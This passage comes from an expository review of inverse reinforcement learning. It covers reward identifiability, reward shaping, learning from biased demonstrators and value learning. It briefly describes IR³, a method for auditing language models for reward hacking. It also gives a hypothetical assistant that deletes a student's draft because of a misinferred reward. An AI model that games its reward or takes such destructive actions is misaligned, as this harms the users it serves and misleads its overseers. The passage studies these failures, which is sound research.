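Combining demonstrations with comparisons makes sense, but the results depend on how they are combined. Brown and colleagues discuss a 2018 Atari system that learned from demonstrations and thousands of comparisons, yet often scored much worse than the demonstrator. They attribute this to a part of its training that always favoured the demonstrator's moves over the alternatives. Developers usually train language models on demonstrations first, then use comparisons to correct them.

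### Recovering the reward a model was trained on

Researchers can also apply IRL with a language model as the demonstrator, to try to recover the reward it was trained on. As with Atari, they can test this against a known reward by choosing the reward and training the model themselves.

In *Insights from the Inverse* (2024), Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues used rewards from a toxicity classifier to train two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic language. They then looked for a new reward that scored non-toxic text above toxic text by a margin, training only a single layer on top of the language model.

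The recovered rewards classified sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger. Joselowitz and colleagues take this as evidence that they had captured the original reward, but these figures measure agreement with toxicity labels rather than with the original reward. The recovered rewards were slightly more accurate than the original one, so they can't have been copies of it. The researchers had also supplied the relevant property by sorting the training sentences by toxicity. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which property to sort by.

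A simpler test compared how the original and recovered rewards ranked one-adjective sentences, and the rank correlation was only 0.40. The recovered reward could identify most of the non-toxic sentences, but it did not reproduce the original reward's ranking.

The researchers next trained new models on the recovered rewards. For the smaller model, the probability of toxic output was 12.4% before any training to reduce toxicity, 6.7% after training with the original reward and 6.2% with the recovered one. For the larger model, the figures were 23.7%, 22.2% and 22.3%. The recovered reward was therefore about as useful as the original, but the original had very little effect on the larger model.

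The method produced 60 reward functions over 60 rounds of training. Eight of them classified text about equally well, but some mainly penalised toxic sentences while others mainly rewarded harmless ones. Joselowitz and colleagues call this variety a strength because the rewards could represent different human preferences. That seems wrong for this experiment. Each model was trained on a single reward, so the variety shows how much uncertainty about that reward remained after observing the model's behaviour, rather than how much people disagree.

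*IR³* (2026) starts from the change that training made instead of from a chosen property. It assumes that RLHF multiplies the probability of each response by an amount that depends on its reward:

P(response after training) = P(response before training) × exp(R/β) / Z

Here β sets how strongly the model resists change. Suppose two responses to the same prompt each had a probability of 20% before training, and training raised one to 40% and lowered the other to 10%. The first is now four times as likely as the second, so their rewards differ by β × log 4, or about 1.4β. Z cancels from this difference because it is the same for every response to a prompt. The method estimates such differences by training a network to pick out one response from the trained model among several from the original.

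The formula describes training that has run to completion. If the developers stop early, the probabilities will have moved less than they would have in full training, and the method will underestimate the reward. But *IR³* doesn't need to recover the exact reward, because it aims to detect reward hacking, where a model earns a high reward in ways its developers didn't intend. An auditor mainly needs to know which habits the training strengthened, including any the developers didn't mean to encourage.

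## Why behaviour alone does not fix the reward

An auditor can live with several rewards that fit, but someone who wants to predict behaviour under new conditions usually can't.

Four different pairs of weights fitted the driver's choices between two routes. In a task with several steps, even more reward functions fit the behaviour, because the analyst also can't tell at which step the reward arrives. The question of whether behaviour determines the reward is older than IRL. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces it to Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether an optimal controller's behaviour reveals the cost function it minimises.

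### Moving the reward to another step

Take any function h that gives each state a number, and change the reward to

new reward = r(s, a) + β·E[h(s′)] − h(s)

where s′ is the next state, E is the average over the states that might come next, and β is the discount factor. This change, called reward shaping, leaves behaviour as it was. Each state's h comes in when the person arrives there and goes out again when she leaves, so the intermediate terms cancel. From a given start, every course of action loses the same amount, h(start). (If the task ends, h has to be zero at the end.) FLORA used the same formula on purpose, to speed up a robot's learning. In IRL, it means that the analyst can't tell the original reward from the shaped one.

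Suppose someone starts at S and can turn left or right, with no discounting. Turning left gives a reward of 1 and leads to L, while turning right gives a reward of 0 and leads to R. From either L or R, the task then ends with a reward of 0. Let h(R) = 3 and h = 0 everywhere else.

| | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Turning left | 1 | 1 |
| Turning right | 0 | 3 |
| Leaving L | 0 | 0 |
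| Leaving R | 0 | −3 |
| **Total for left, then for right** | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| **The same, after the destinations swap** | 1 and 0 | −2 and 3 |

Before the swap, both rewards predict that she turns left on 73% of trips. After it, turning left leads to R and turning right leads to L. The true reward still predicts 73%, but the shaped one predicts less than 1%. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) gives a version in which the agent returns to S after every trip, so it repeats the mistake forever.

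The shaped reward fails because the table assigns the 3 to turning right. If the 3 were assigned to arriving at R, it would move with R to the new position and cancel out as before. But every right turn in the original record leads to R, so the record is consistent with either assignment.

Other choices of h change what the person seems to want. With h(L) = −1 and h = 0 elsewhere, turning left gives a reward of 0 and leaving L gives a reward of 1. She now seems to like L rather than left turns, so after the swap she would turn right to get there. Both preferences produce the same recorded behaviour until the destinations change.

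### Every reward that fits

As the section on animal behaviour showed, the logarithm of the observed choice probabilities is a reward that fits the behaviour perfectly but does not explain it. In this example, that reward is −0.31 for turning left, −1.31 for turning right, and 0 for leaving L or R, where only one action is available.

Cao and colleagues prove that every other fitting reward is this one plus shaping. If we measure reward in units that make the softmax scale equal to 1, the formula is

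r(s, a) = log P(a | s) + v(s) − β·E[v(s′)]

where v can be any function of the state, and turns out to be the value of each state under the resulting reward. Setting v to zero gives the logarithm alone. Setting v(S) = 1.31 turns −0.31 and −1.31 into 1 and 0, the true reward. Setting v(R) = −3 as well gives the shaped reward in the table.

With n states and k actions, the reward has n × k entries, but the choice probabilities supply only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because they must add up to one in each state. That leaves one unknown number for every state, even if the analyst knows the policy exactly. Limiting the reward to a few features can exclude most candidate rewards, but the accuracy of the result then depends on which features are chosen.

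### Separating the reward from the shaping

As the section on video games explained, adversarial IRL learns the empty reward, log P(a | s), if the reward can depend on the action. Fu and colleagues therefore split what its discriminator learns into two parts:

f = g(s) + β·h(s′) − h(s)

Here g is the reward and may depend only on the state, while h absorbs the shaping. Training repeats three steps.

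1. Let the current policy act, and record what it does.
2. Adjust g and h so that the discriminator separates the expert's steps from the policy's. It calculates the probability that a step came from the expert as exp(f) / (exp(f) + P(a | s)), where P(a | s) is the current policy's probability of that action.
3. Improve the policy, with f − log P(a | s) as its reward.

When the policy matches the expert, the discriminator can't tell them apart and outputs one half for every step. This means exp(f) equals the expert's probability of the action, so f as a whole is still the empty reward. But g depends only on the current state, so it can't favour one action over another. Only h can, by assigning a higher value to the next state. So h must equal the value of each state, which leaves the true reward in g, up to a constant.

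Besides a softmax demonstrator and successful training, the proof requires that the true reward depend only on the state and that an action taken in a given state always lead to the same next state. A chain of links must also connect all the states, where two states are linked if the demonstrator could reach either of them in one step from the same state.

Without the links, the reward can be ambiguous, as in a task that strictly alternates between junctions and roads. We could add 1 to the reward at every junction and subtract 1/β on every road without changing any choice, because each subtraction cancels the addition before it. If the person can also wait where she is, the task no longer strictly alternates and this ambiguity disappears.

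Cao and colleagues point out that Fu and colleagues' condition is imprecise about the role of actions. If there is only one action and chance decides where it leads, all the states may be linked, yet an observer learns nothing about the reward from seeing someone take it. Cao and colleagues extend the result to uncertain outcomes, provided that each state offers at least as many independent actions as there are possible next states.

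The most limiting condition is that the reward can depend only on states. If the person at S likes turning left for its own sake, a state-only reward can fit her choices only by making L more attractive than R, which wrongly predicts that she will turn right after the swap. Taxi drivers' dislike of certain turns would cause the same problem, unless the state also included the last turn.

### An ant with two disabled legs

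Fu and colleagues tested the method on simulated tasks whose reward they knew. In small random environments with 16 states, the version whose reward depended only on the state recovered the true reward. A version whose reward could also depend on the action did not, and when the researchers changed the dynamics, its reward produced a policy only slightly better than random.

In a maze, the demonstrator had to get past a wall through an opening on the left. The researchers then moved the opening to the right. Only the reward that depended on state alone consistently led a new policy to the goal, while the action-dependent rewards encouraged the old path, which was now blocked.

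The hardest test used a four-legged "ant". The researchers inferred a reward from an ant running forwards, then shrank and disabled its two front legs and trained a new policy on that reward. Under the new policy, the ant turned to face forwards and crawled with its hind legs, a gait not seen in the demonstrations. This policy scored 130.3 on average, while a policy copied from the healthy ant scored −58.8 and didn't move the ant forward.

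This is good evidence that a reward can transfer where copied behaviour fails. But a policy trained on the true reward scored 315.5, so Fu and colleagues' phrase "optimal or near-optimal behavior" describes the maze results better than the ant results.

Restricting the reward to depend only on the state can also lower performance when the agent and its environment stay the same. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated running animal, the state-only version scored 892, compared with 1,840 when the reward could also depend on the action.

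Fu and colleagues also note that the reward can lose the corrections it made for earlier policies, because during training it mainly has to correct the current policy's mistakes. A new policy that starts from scratch then gets poor guidance. They reduced the problem by keeping examples from the previous 20 rounds. The same kind of problem may help explain why the finished cost function for pouring almonds guided a new controller so poorly.

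### Knowing one reward in each state

If the analyst already knows the reward for one action in every state, Cao and colleagues' formula determines the rewards for all the other actions. It gives one equation per state, with one unknown, v, for each state. With a discount factor below 1, these equations have exactly one solution.

In the example, suppose we know that the reward is 0 for turning right and for leaving L or R. Then v(L) and v(R) are both 0. For turning right, the formula gives 0 = −1.31 + v(S) − v(R), so v(S) is 1.31. The reward for turning left must therefore be −0.31 + 1.31 = 1, which is correct.

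The study of fiction readers did this by setting the reward for giving up to zero. Rust's bus model similarly assumes that replacing an engine costs the same at any mileage. This would be wrong if, say, an older engine fetched less as scrap.

An analyst can easily make such assumptions but can't test them against the record. If the true reward is −3 for leaving R and 3 for turning right, an analyst who assumes both are zero will still fit every trip but will mispredict what happens after the swap. The assumption needs support from outside the record, such as a bill or an interview.

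### Watching in a second environment

Observing the same person after the swap is a more direct remedy. Write "left" and "right" for what the two turns pay, and L and R for what leaving each place pays. If she turns left on 73% of trips in both environments, the log-odds give two equations:

left + L − right − R = 1 (original destinations)

left + R − right − L = 1 (swapped destinations)

Adding the two equations shows that the reward for turning left is 1 higher than for turning right, and subtracting them shows that L and R have the same reward. If she had liked L rather than turning left, she would have turned left only 27% of the time after the swap. The second equation would then equal −1, and the solution would assign the extra reward of 1 to L.

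Cao and colleagues prove the general result that behaviour in two environments with the same reward but different dynamics or discount factors determines the reward up to a constant, provided that the environments differ enough. They differ enough when adding a constant is the only change to the reward that counts as shaping in both.

Observing the person in a second environment also makes the theory testable. Some reward always fits her behaviour in one environment, but there may be no single reward that fits her behaviour in both. If there isn't, her reward differed between the two environments, or some other assumption about her is wrong.

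The theorem assumes that the analyst knows each policy exactly, and small errors can greatly distort the estimated reward when the environments are similar. Suppose the destinations swap on 1% of trips in the second environment. An error of 0.1 in the difference between the two log-odds would then change the estimated gap between L and R by 5, far larger than anything in the true reward. It can also be hard to find two environments in which people want the same things. A doctor who moves to another hospital meets different patients and equipment, but she may also adopt her new colleagues' priorities.

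A deadline can sometimes replace the second environment. With one step left, the person has little future to consider, so her choice shows which immediate rewards she prefers. Her earlier choices then show how much she values the states they lead to. Cao and colleagues show that this can determine the reward up to a constant if the reward stays the same as the deadline approaches, the analyst knows what the final state is worth, and the available paths are varied enough. The analyst also needs many recorded attempts to estimate a separate policy for each amount of time remaining.

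### Choosing where to watch

Two environments may be enough in theory, but an analyst with a hundred to choose from still has to decide which to use. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that makes this choice. It first cycles through all the environments to get a rough estimate of the reward. Then it repeatedly selects the environment where a new demonstration would be most informative about the parts of the reward that remain uncertain.

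In one test, the researchers generated 100 small mazes with randomly placed walls and three goals of unknown value. Active selection without the initial cycle did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. It often chose mazes where walls blocked every goal. These mazes are informative because the simulated expert wanders evenly through the squares it can reach, which shows that those squares are equally valuable.

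The researchers also generated sets of ten random environments, collected 100 demonstrations from each set, and tested the inferred rewards in 1,000 new environments. In one kind of set, the environments all differed from each other by about the same amount, while the other kind mixed similar environments with unusual ones. The table gives the largest shortfall from the best achievable result, multiplied by 100, so lower is better.

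| Method | Evenly different | Unevenly different |
|---|---|---|
| Active selection without the initial cycle | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active selection after the initial cycle | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behaviour cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Using several environments helped much more than choosing cleverly among them when the differences were even, but the choice mattered more when they were uneven. The last two rows count against the usual argument for IRL, because a reward inferred in a single environment transferred worse than a cloned policy.

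Villin and colleagues can guarantee good results only with the initial cycle, although their method worked better without it. They also assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that they know how consistent the expert is. All their experts were simulated, and real demonstrators also make mistakes that softmax doesn't describe, which the next section covers. The approach suits a laboratory that can easily change an object's friction, or a driving simulator that can change the weather. It would be much harder to use in an intensive-care ward, where nobody can change how patients respond to a drug.

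### Predictions that don't need a unique reward

If a new environment depends on a part of the reward that none of the observed environments reveals, more demonstrations from the observed environments can't remove the resulting error. But Villin and colleagues' analysis also shows that this error disappears when the new environment depends only on parts of the reward that the observed ones reveal. Some predictions are therefore safe even though many reward functions fit the observed behaviour.

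After some changes, the shaping terms still cancel, so the true and shaped rewards predict the same behaviour. For example, if someone adds a bonus of 1 to turning left and leaves the destinations alone, left beats right by 2 to 0 under both rewards, and both predict that she turns left 88% of the time. The next table applies the same reasoning to other changes, again for rewards that differ only by shaping.

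| Change | Do all these rewards predict the same behaviour? |
|---|---|
| An action pays a known amount more or less | Yes |
| An action is no longer available | Yes |
| Actions lead to different states | Not in general |
| The person cares more or less about the future | Not in general |

This is encouraging for route choice. If a city closes a bridge, drivers lose some moves, but the remaining moves still lead to the same roads. Shaping therefore can't make the prediction wrong, although congestion can. The roadworks in the worked example were harder to predict for because the delay changed route A's reward by an unknown amount that depended on the minute weight.

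In Todd and Wolpin's model, at least, the subsidies to Mexican families changed the reward for attending school but not the consequences of attending. Their prediction therefore didn't require a unique reward in this respect, though it did require weighing subsidies correctly against wages. By contrast, Rust's two models of Harold Zurcher predicted different demand at other engine prices because only one took future costs into account. The models differed in their discount factors, and shaping doesn't cover that difference.

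### Acting on the average reward

Sometimes the dynamics have changed and someone has to choose a policy without further data. Many methods pick one of the rewards that fit the behaviour, with no guarantee that it is close to the true one. A more cautious approach is to choose the policy with the best worst-case result across all the fitting rewards, but this can be too conservative and hard to compute. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes minimising the average loss over all the fitting rewards as a compromise.

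A policy's value is a sum of rewards, so its average value under many reward functions equals its value under their average. The planner therefore needs only this average reward function, or "centroid".

The set of rewards that fit the behaviour is unbounded, so averaging over it requires limits. Limiting each entry of the reward to between −1 and 1 favours some policies, because more of the rewards within those limits lead to them. Lazzati and Metelli instead limit the values of states and the advantages of actions. With suitable limits, each possible policy gets an equal share of the rewards.

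For a softmax demonstrator, the resulting average is log P(a | s), the empty reward. By Cao and colleagues' formula, every fitting reward is log P(a | s) plus a term that depends on v. The boundary is symmetric in v, so these terms average out to zero. If the demonstrator always takes the best action, the average reward is 1 for each action she took in a state she visited, and 0 for the other actions in that state.

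An analyst can estimate these averages by counting actions, without knowing the dynamics. Unlike a cloned policy, a planner that uses them can start from a state the demonstrator never visited and search for a way back to states where it can repeat her actions. It can also obey new restrictions, such as a ban on entering certain squares. In simulations that reversed every arrow in a grid, the planner still tried to repeat the demonstrated actions as much as possible.

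That is a sensible default if the actions themselves matter, but not if they were only a way to get somewhere. In the two-turn example, the average reward is still higher for turning left after the swap. This is correct if the person likes turning left, but wrong if they want to reach L. The terms that would distinguish these two explanations have cancelled out, so the method doesn't compare them.

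The equal treatment of policies also holds only in the environment where the demonstrations took place. Lazzati and Metelli note that it may fail in a new one, which is where the method would be used. They present their weighting as a mathematical tool rather than a belief about what people want. Someone who knows even a little about the demonstrator, such as that she was looking for water, could probably do better by using it to exclude some rewards before averaging.

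## Demonstrators who make mistakes

Softmax choice allows only for random mistakes. If a driver occasionally takes the worse of two routes, her mistakes average out over enough trips. But people also repeat the same mistake because they believe something false, put things off or don't plan far enough ahead. Because these mistakes don't average out, a longer record makes the analyst more confident in the wrong reward.

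### A closed café

Suppose a woman can spend her lunch break at her desk or walk to a café. A drink has a reward of 3 for her and the walk has a reward of −1, so going is worth 2 more than staying. If she chooses by softmax, she goes 88% of the time. Sometimes the café closes without notice, but she always assumes it is open, so she sets out on 88% of those days too.

An analyst has a list of the closures and assumes the demonstrator has one too. In the record, she goes equally often whether or not she can get a drink, so the analyst concludes that the drink is worth nothing to her and the walk is worth 2.

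| | True reward | Inferred reward |
|---|---|---|
| Drink | 3 | 0 |
| Walk | −1 | 2 |
| Predicted share of days she goes, with no notice of closures | 88% | 88% |
| Predicted share of closed days she goes, if the café posts a notice | 27% | 88% |

The inferred reward fits the record perfectly, but an assistant that relied on it wouldn't tell her that the café was closed. Assuming random error wouldn't help the analyst either, because random error pushes a softmax choice towards an even split but never makes the worse of two options the more common one. If she knew about the closures, going 88% of the time could only mean that she liked the walk.

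The café example comes from Steinhardt and Evans, whose essay on the AI Alignment Forum describes how IRL goes wrong when its model of the person is inaccurate.

### Actions, knowledge and plans

An IRL algorithm can infer the wrong reward if it is given the wrong set of available actions. A lorry driver who never takes a certain road may seem to dislike it, even though she avoids it only because her lorry doesn't fit under the bridge. It can also be unclear what counts as an action. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a pilot who hits back by reflex when someone attacks him. Labelling the blow as a choice assumes one side of a debate about the mind, and the algorithm can't check the label because it has no data on what happened in his head.

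An observer can just as easily misjudge what a person knows. Someone who takes a drug that doesn't work may believe it works, have picked up the wrong pill, or want the side effects. An observer who doesn't realize that someone keeps forgetting her password may conclude that she enjoys resetting it.

Long-term plans cause a different problem. Suppose someone does boring work for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring work correctly predicts 99 of the 100 days. A model that includes the goal could predict all 100, but if it gets two days wrong, it scores worse than the model that is wrong about what she wants.

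One could object that the details of her work would show what she was aiming for, so the right model would predict better. Steinhardt and Evans call this reasonable but point to the history of language modelling, where simple models that ignored grammar predicted text better than models built around it. The available data are also limited because websites mostly record short stretches of many people's behaviour. A log may show a student reading course notes but not the exam or the internship that followed.

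### Putting it off

People who procrastinate can appear not to care about a task that matters to them. Steinhardt and Evans simulated a person, Alice, who has nine days to do a tedious task and does it on the last day. Finishing earlier is slightly better, so a fully rational person would do the task on the first day or not at all.

The first model fitted to Alice's choices assumed a softmax rule with an unknown amount of noise. After she had waited six days, it gave a very high probability that she valued the finished task less than the effort it would take. When she did the work, the estimate returned roughly to where it had started, because the model attributed the whole sequence to noise. The second model allowed for hyperbolic discounting, a common description of procrastination, and never gave a high probability that she didn't care about the task.

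With a fixed discount factor, someone who prefers the later of two payments will still prefer it as the dates approach. Hyperbolic discounting instead divides a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k measures the person's impatience. With k = 1 per day, a person values $100 today at 100 and $110 tomorrow at 55, so she takes the $100. If the same payments are 30 and 31 days away, she values them at 3.23 and 3.44, so she plans to wait for the $110, but she changes her mind when the day of the first payment comes.

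*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) presents a method that estimates a person's preferences, beliefs, impatience and random error together from their behaviour. In the main example, someone takes the shortest path to a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. If she had wanted a doughnut all along, she would probably have gone to another branch of the same shop that was closer to where she started. The method's main explanation is that she prefers the café but didn't foresee that the doughnut shop would tempt her.

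In another test, the person chose doughnuts twice and the café once. The method gave a 59% probability that she preferred the café, which is suitably cautious for three observations. A model that did not allow for this kind of inconsistency inferred that she preferred doughnuts.

The researchers also asked 120 people to rate explanations for two paths. They gave the highest ratings to giving in to temptation and to taking a detour to avoid it. This shows that the method's inferences somewhat resemble people's, although the participants had already seen the person go to the café twice, which gave them a strong hint about her preference.

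The method can only account for biases that its designers thought of. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline because she underestimated the work. An analyst who accounts for hyperbolic discounting but not for this error may infer that she enjoys long nights of writing, and an assistant that optimises for that inferred reward might delete her draft so that she can enjoy writing it again.

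### Why behaviour can't reveal the bias

It would be better to infer the bias from the data as well, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone doesn't contain enough information to do so. They describe a person as a reward function plus a planner, a rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The person's biases and false beliefs are part of the planner. The analyst sees only the policy, and many pairs of planner and reward function produce the same policy.

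Suppose, for simplicity, that the woman in the example goes to the café every day. All of these pairs fit.

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Assumes the café is open and chooses the best option | Likes the drink, dislikes the walk |
| Knows when the café is closed and chooses the best option | Likes the walk |
| Goes to the café whatever the reward is | Zero everywhere |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for going, 0 for staying |
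| Assumes the café is open and chooses the worst option | Dislikes the drink, likes the walk |

Because a planner can produce the same policy whatever its reward, as the third one does, every reward function fits every policy. Watching the person in more environments, which helped in the last section, doesn't solve this problem, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the analyst knows what she would do in every situation. They also apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever a helper does, some reward function that fits her behaviour would make the helper's loss at least half the largest possible loss.

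When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Their argument has four steps.

1. A program for any pair that fits can also produce the policy, with a few extra lines that run the planner on the reward.
2. A program for the policy needs only a few more lines to become a planner that follows the policy regardless, paired with a reward of zero.
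3. This empty pair is therefore almost as short as the shortest pair that fits. The same is true of a reward of 1 for whatever the person does, paired with a planner that maximises immediate reward.
4. Reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner choose the worst option also takes very little code. So a person who is trying to fail at the opposite goal is about as simple as the sensible explanation.

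### Does the argument work?

These steps show that the empty pairs are nearly the shortest, but not that they are shorter than the sensible pair. If the sensible pair were the shortest of all, favouring simple programs could still pick it out. The usual way of doing this halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit of length, so an explanation ten bits longer is about a thousand times less likely.

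Armstrong and Mindermann therefore need the sensible pair to be clearly longer than the empty ones. They conjecture that it is, based on several observations. A sensible pair must specify the strength of every bias. In one experiment, for instance, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is irrational, and after centuries of trying, nobody has found a simple way to separate a person's values from her errors.

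This is good evidence that the sensible pair is complicated. But human behaviour is complicated too, and the shortest way to describe what someone does may be to describe what she wants and what mistakes she makes. The empty pairs would then contain the sensible explanation, plus a few lines that restate it in another form.

Even so, relying on simplicity would be unwise. A gap of ten bits is so small that a different programming language could reverse it, and there is no agreed way to choose the language. The analyst needs another reason to reject the idea that the woman is trying to have a bad lunch.

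### What would have to be added

Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "normative assumptions" for the missing beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People must already share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about what others want.

*Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) explains that the result doesn't imply that we can never know what people want, and considers how much extra information we would need. In its optimistic scenario, a few labelled examples of biases and preferences are enough for an algorithm to start understanding psychology papers and novels, from which it can learn the rest. In its pessimistic scenario, biases and preferences are too entangled for a few examples to be enough. The social security effect, for instance, is formally very similar to a taste. An algorithm that can't tell the two apart would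 treat a psychology paper only as an example of what psychologists write, and wouldn't learn about biases from it.

He doesn't say which scenario is more likely. Today's language models can name the well-known biases, which is mildly encouraging, but he was worried about cases that nobody has labelled.

Evidence about how a person makes decisions could also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, but Bob is acting as if his is even stronger. She calls his bet, either because she wants his money and thinks her hand is better, or because she wants to flatter him by losing and thinks, from the way he is acting, that his is better. The two rewards are exact opposites. Reading her decision procedure could show which one she has if we knew what its parts meant, but working that out for a human brain is a hard problem in itself.

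Replying to Armstrong, Sammy Martin suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of. A smoker who wishes she could quit smokes but disapproves of smoking, and the difference is a clue to her bias. Approval has its own biases, though, so someone would still have to decide whether to trust her behaviour or her approval when they conflict.

### Learning the planner

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data with as few assumptions as possible. They first assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. This isn't enough, because someone who always tries to fail at the opposite goal also plans consistently. They therefore added the assumption either that the person is close to optimal or that the analyst knows what she wanted in some of the tasks.

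With known rewards, the method has two stages.

1. Train a neural network to predict the person's policy from the map of a task and her reward in it.
2. Keep the network fixed and, for each new task, search for the reward that makes its prediction match what she does.

Without known rewards, the method starts from a near-optimal planner and then adjusts the planner and the rewards to fit her behaviour.

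The researchers tested both versions on simulated people moving around a grid. Some procrastinated, some misjudged risks, and some looked only a few steps ahead. Learning the planner could give better rewards than assuming the wrong bias. But this gain was much smaller than the loss from replacing an exact planning algorithm with a neural network approximation, even when the researchers gave the method some of the rewards.

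The result may reflect the limits of 2019's networks more than a flaw in the idea. The assumptions are harder to improve. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different tasks, and it is hard to find tasks outside games and laboratories where we know what someone wanted. They recommend combining learning from data with what psychologists already know about biases.

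### Errors that do little harm

No model of a person will ever be perfect, so it matters how much errors in the model affect the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that under certain conditions small errors in the model cause only small errors in the reward, and reports the same result in simulations with several biases.

This is reassuring for an analyst whose estimate of someone's impatience is slightly off. But the analyst has to know that the error is small, and accurate predictions don't show this. The café analyst inferred a reward with the wrong sign for the walk, yet predicted every choice as well as a correct model would have.

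Mistakes can even be informative if the analyst knows about them. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a dangerous hole lies near two rewards. A rational person keeps away from the hole regardless of which reward she prefers, so her behaviour doesn't reveal her preference. An overoptimistic person risks the hole to reach the reward she prefers, so the analyst can tell which one it is.

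Decisions made with incomplete information can be informative for a similar reason. Suppose a doctor sees only patients who are obviously ill or obviously well. She treats the first group and sends the second home, so we learn nothing about how she weighs a missed illness against an unnecessary treatment. If she also sees doubtful cases and starts treating at a 20% chance of illness, we can infer that she considers a missed illness four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) proves that greater uncertainty makes such trade-offs easier to identify, and that it can reveal them exactly even when the person doesn't decide optimally. The result covers single yes-or-no decisions, which are much simpler than a sequence of choices.

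### Learning from several imperfect people

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, don't model the mistakes at all. They ask only how much each demonstrator's mistakes could cost, and keep every reward function r that satisfies

(best possible value under r) − (demonstrator's value under r) ≤ ε

where ε is a limit that the analyst declares for that demonstrator. Rewards have to be on a common scale, or shrinking them all would satisfy any limit. With several demonstrators, a reward has to satisfy all of their limits.

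Suppose three drivers each pass through the same three junctions. At each junction, the correct turn is worth 1 and the wrong turn 0. Each driver makes one mistake, at a different junction, so each loses 1, and the analyst sets every limit at 1. The table covers the rewards that reverse the values at some of the junctions.

| Candidate reward | Largest loss among the drivers | Within the limit? |
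|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | Yes |
| Values reversed at one junction | 2 | No |
| Values reversed at two junctions | 3 | No |
| Values reversed at all three | 2 | No |

Only the true reward survives, although none of the drivers chose the best route. If we add a fourth junction where all three turn the wrong way, and raise the limits to 2, a reward that reverses the values at that junction also survives, because it cuts each driver's loss to 1. The method can't detect a mistake that every demonstrator makes, and recording more people who make the same mistake won't help.

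If the limits are correct, the true reward is never ruled out, and each new demonstrator can only rule out more of the others. Kim and colleagues also prove two bounds on how far from optimal the best policy can be under the remaining rewards. This gap is small if some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost like the best policy and their limits are low. It can also be small when no demonstrator is close to the best policy, provided that every badly wrong reward would put some demonstrator over their limit, as in the three-junction example.

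As in Ng and Russell's original problem, a reward that is the same everywhere always fits. To avoid choosing it, the method selects, from the rewards that fit, the one under which the demonstrators most outperform a policy known to be bad, such as acting at random.

The main experiment used a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals. In one version, the first simulated demonstrator knew how to use one portal, the second knew two, and so on. In the other, each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal, and no two knew the same one. The table shows how much the best policy under the true reward loses when evaluated with the inferred reward, so lower is better.

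| Demonstrators | Method | One demonstrator | Twenty demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows more than the last | Kim and colleagues | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Each knows more than the last | Maximum entropy IRL | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows one different portal | Kim and colleagues | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows one different portal | Maximum entropy IRL | 0.564 | 0.550 |

Maximum entropy IRL did badly because it gives high rewards to whatever demonstrators do often, and these demonstrators often did the wrong thing. The result in the second version is more impressive, since the twentieth demonstrator in the first version was optimal. But a reward that is the same everywhere would score a perfect 0 on this measure, so the scores don't measure how well the rewards separate good policies from bad ones.

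A test with a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, avoids this problem. Five simulated demonstrators solved arithmetic problems by calling tools such as "add" and "divide", and each could use only one of the five tools correctly. The researchers measured how often the learned scores ranked a fully correct answer above a nearly correct one. Scoring both answers equally would give 50%. Their method reached 63.7% with one demonstrator and 75.2% with all five, while maximum entropy IRL averaged 32.3%.

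T-REX, the Atari method that learns from ranked recordings, can also outperform its demonstrators, but someone has to rank the recordings. That is hard when one person is good at adding and another at dividing. A limit on each person's losses doesn't require a ranking, but the analyst needs a way to set it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the true limits may be unknown, and suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while monitoring performance on separate data.

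That requires a way to measure performance without knowing the reward. The analyst cannot tell from the demonstrations alone when a limit is too tight. Such a limit may exclude the true reward, but a reward that is the same everywhere satisfies any limit, so the analyst will always find a reward that fits.

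## From single tasks to human values

Each study so far inferred a reward for one kind of task. Some researchers want to learn what people value in general, so that a machine could act well in situations nobody has met before. AI safety researchers call this ambitious value learning. The goal is a function that a machine could pursue better than people can, improving the world for them as it does. Narrow value learning aims only for the behaviour people want in one domain, which need not carry over to new circumstances.

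Almost all IRL research is narrow in this sense. Even the new boxes in the FLORA experiments and the ant with two disabled legs were small departures from the demonstrations. But domains range from very narrow, such as learning which food someone likes, to wide, such as working out her life goals and helping her achieve them.

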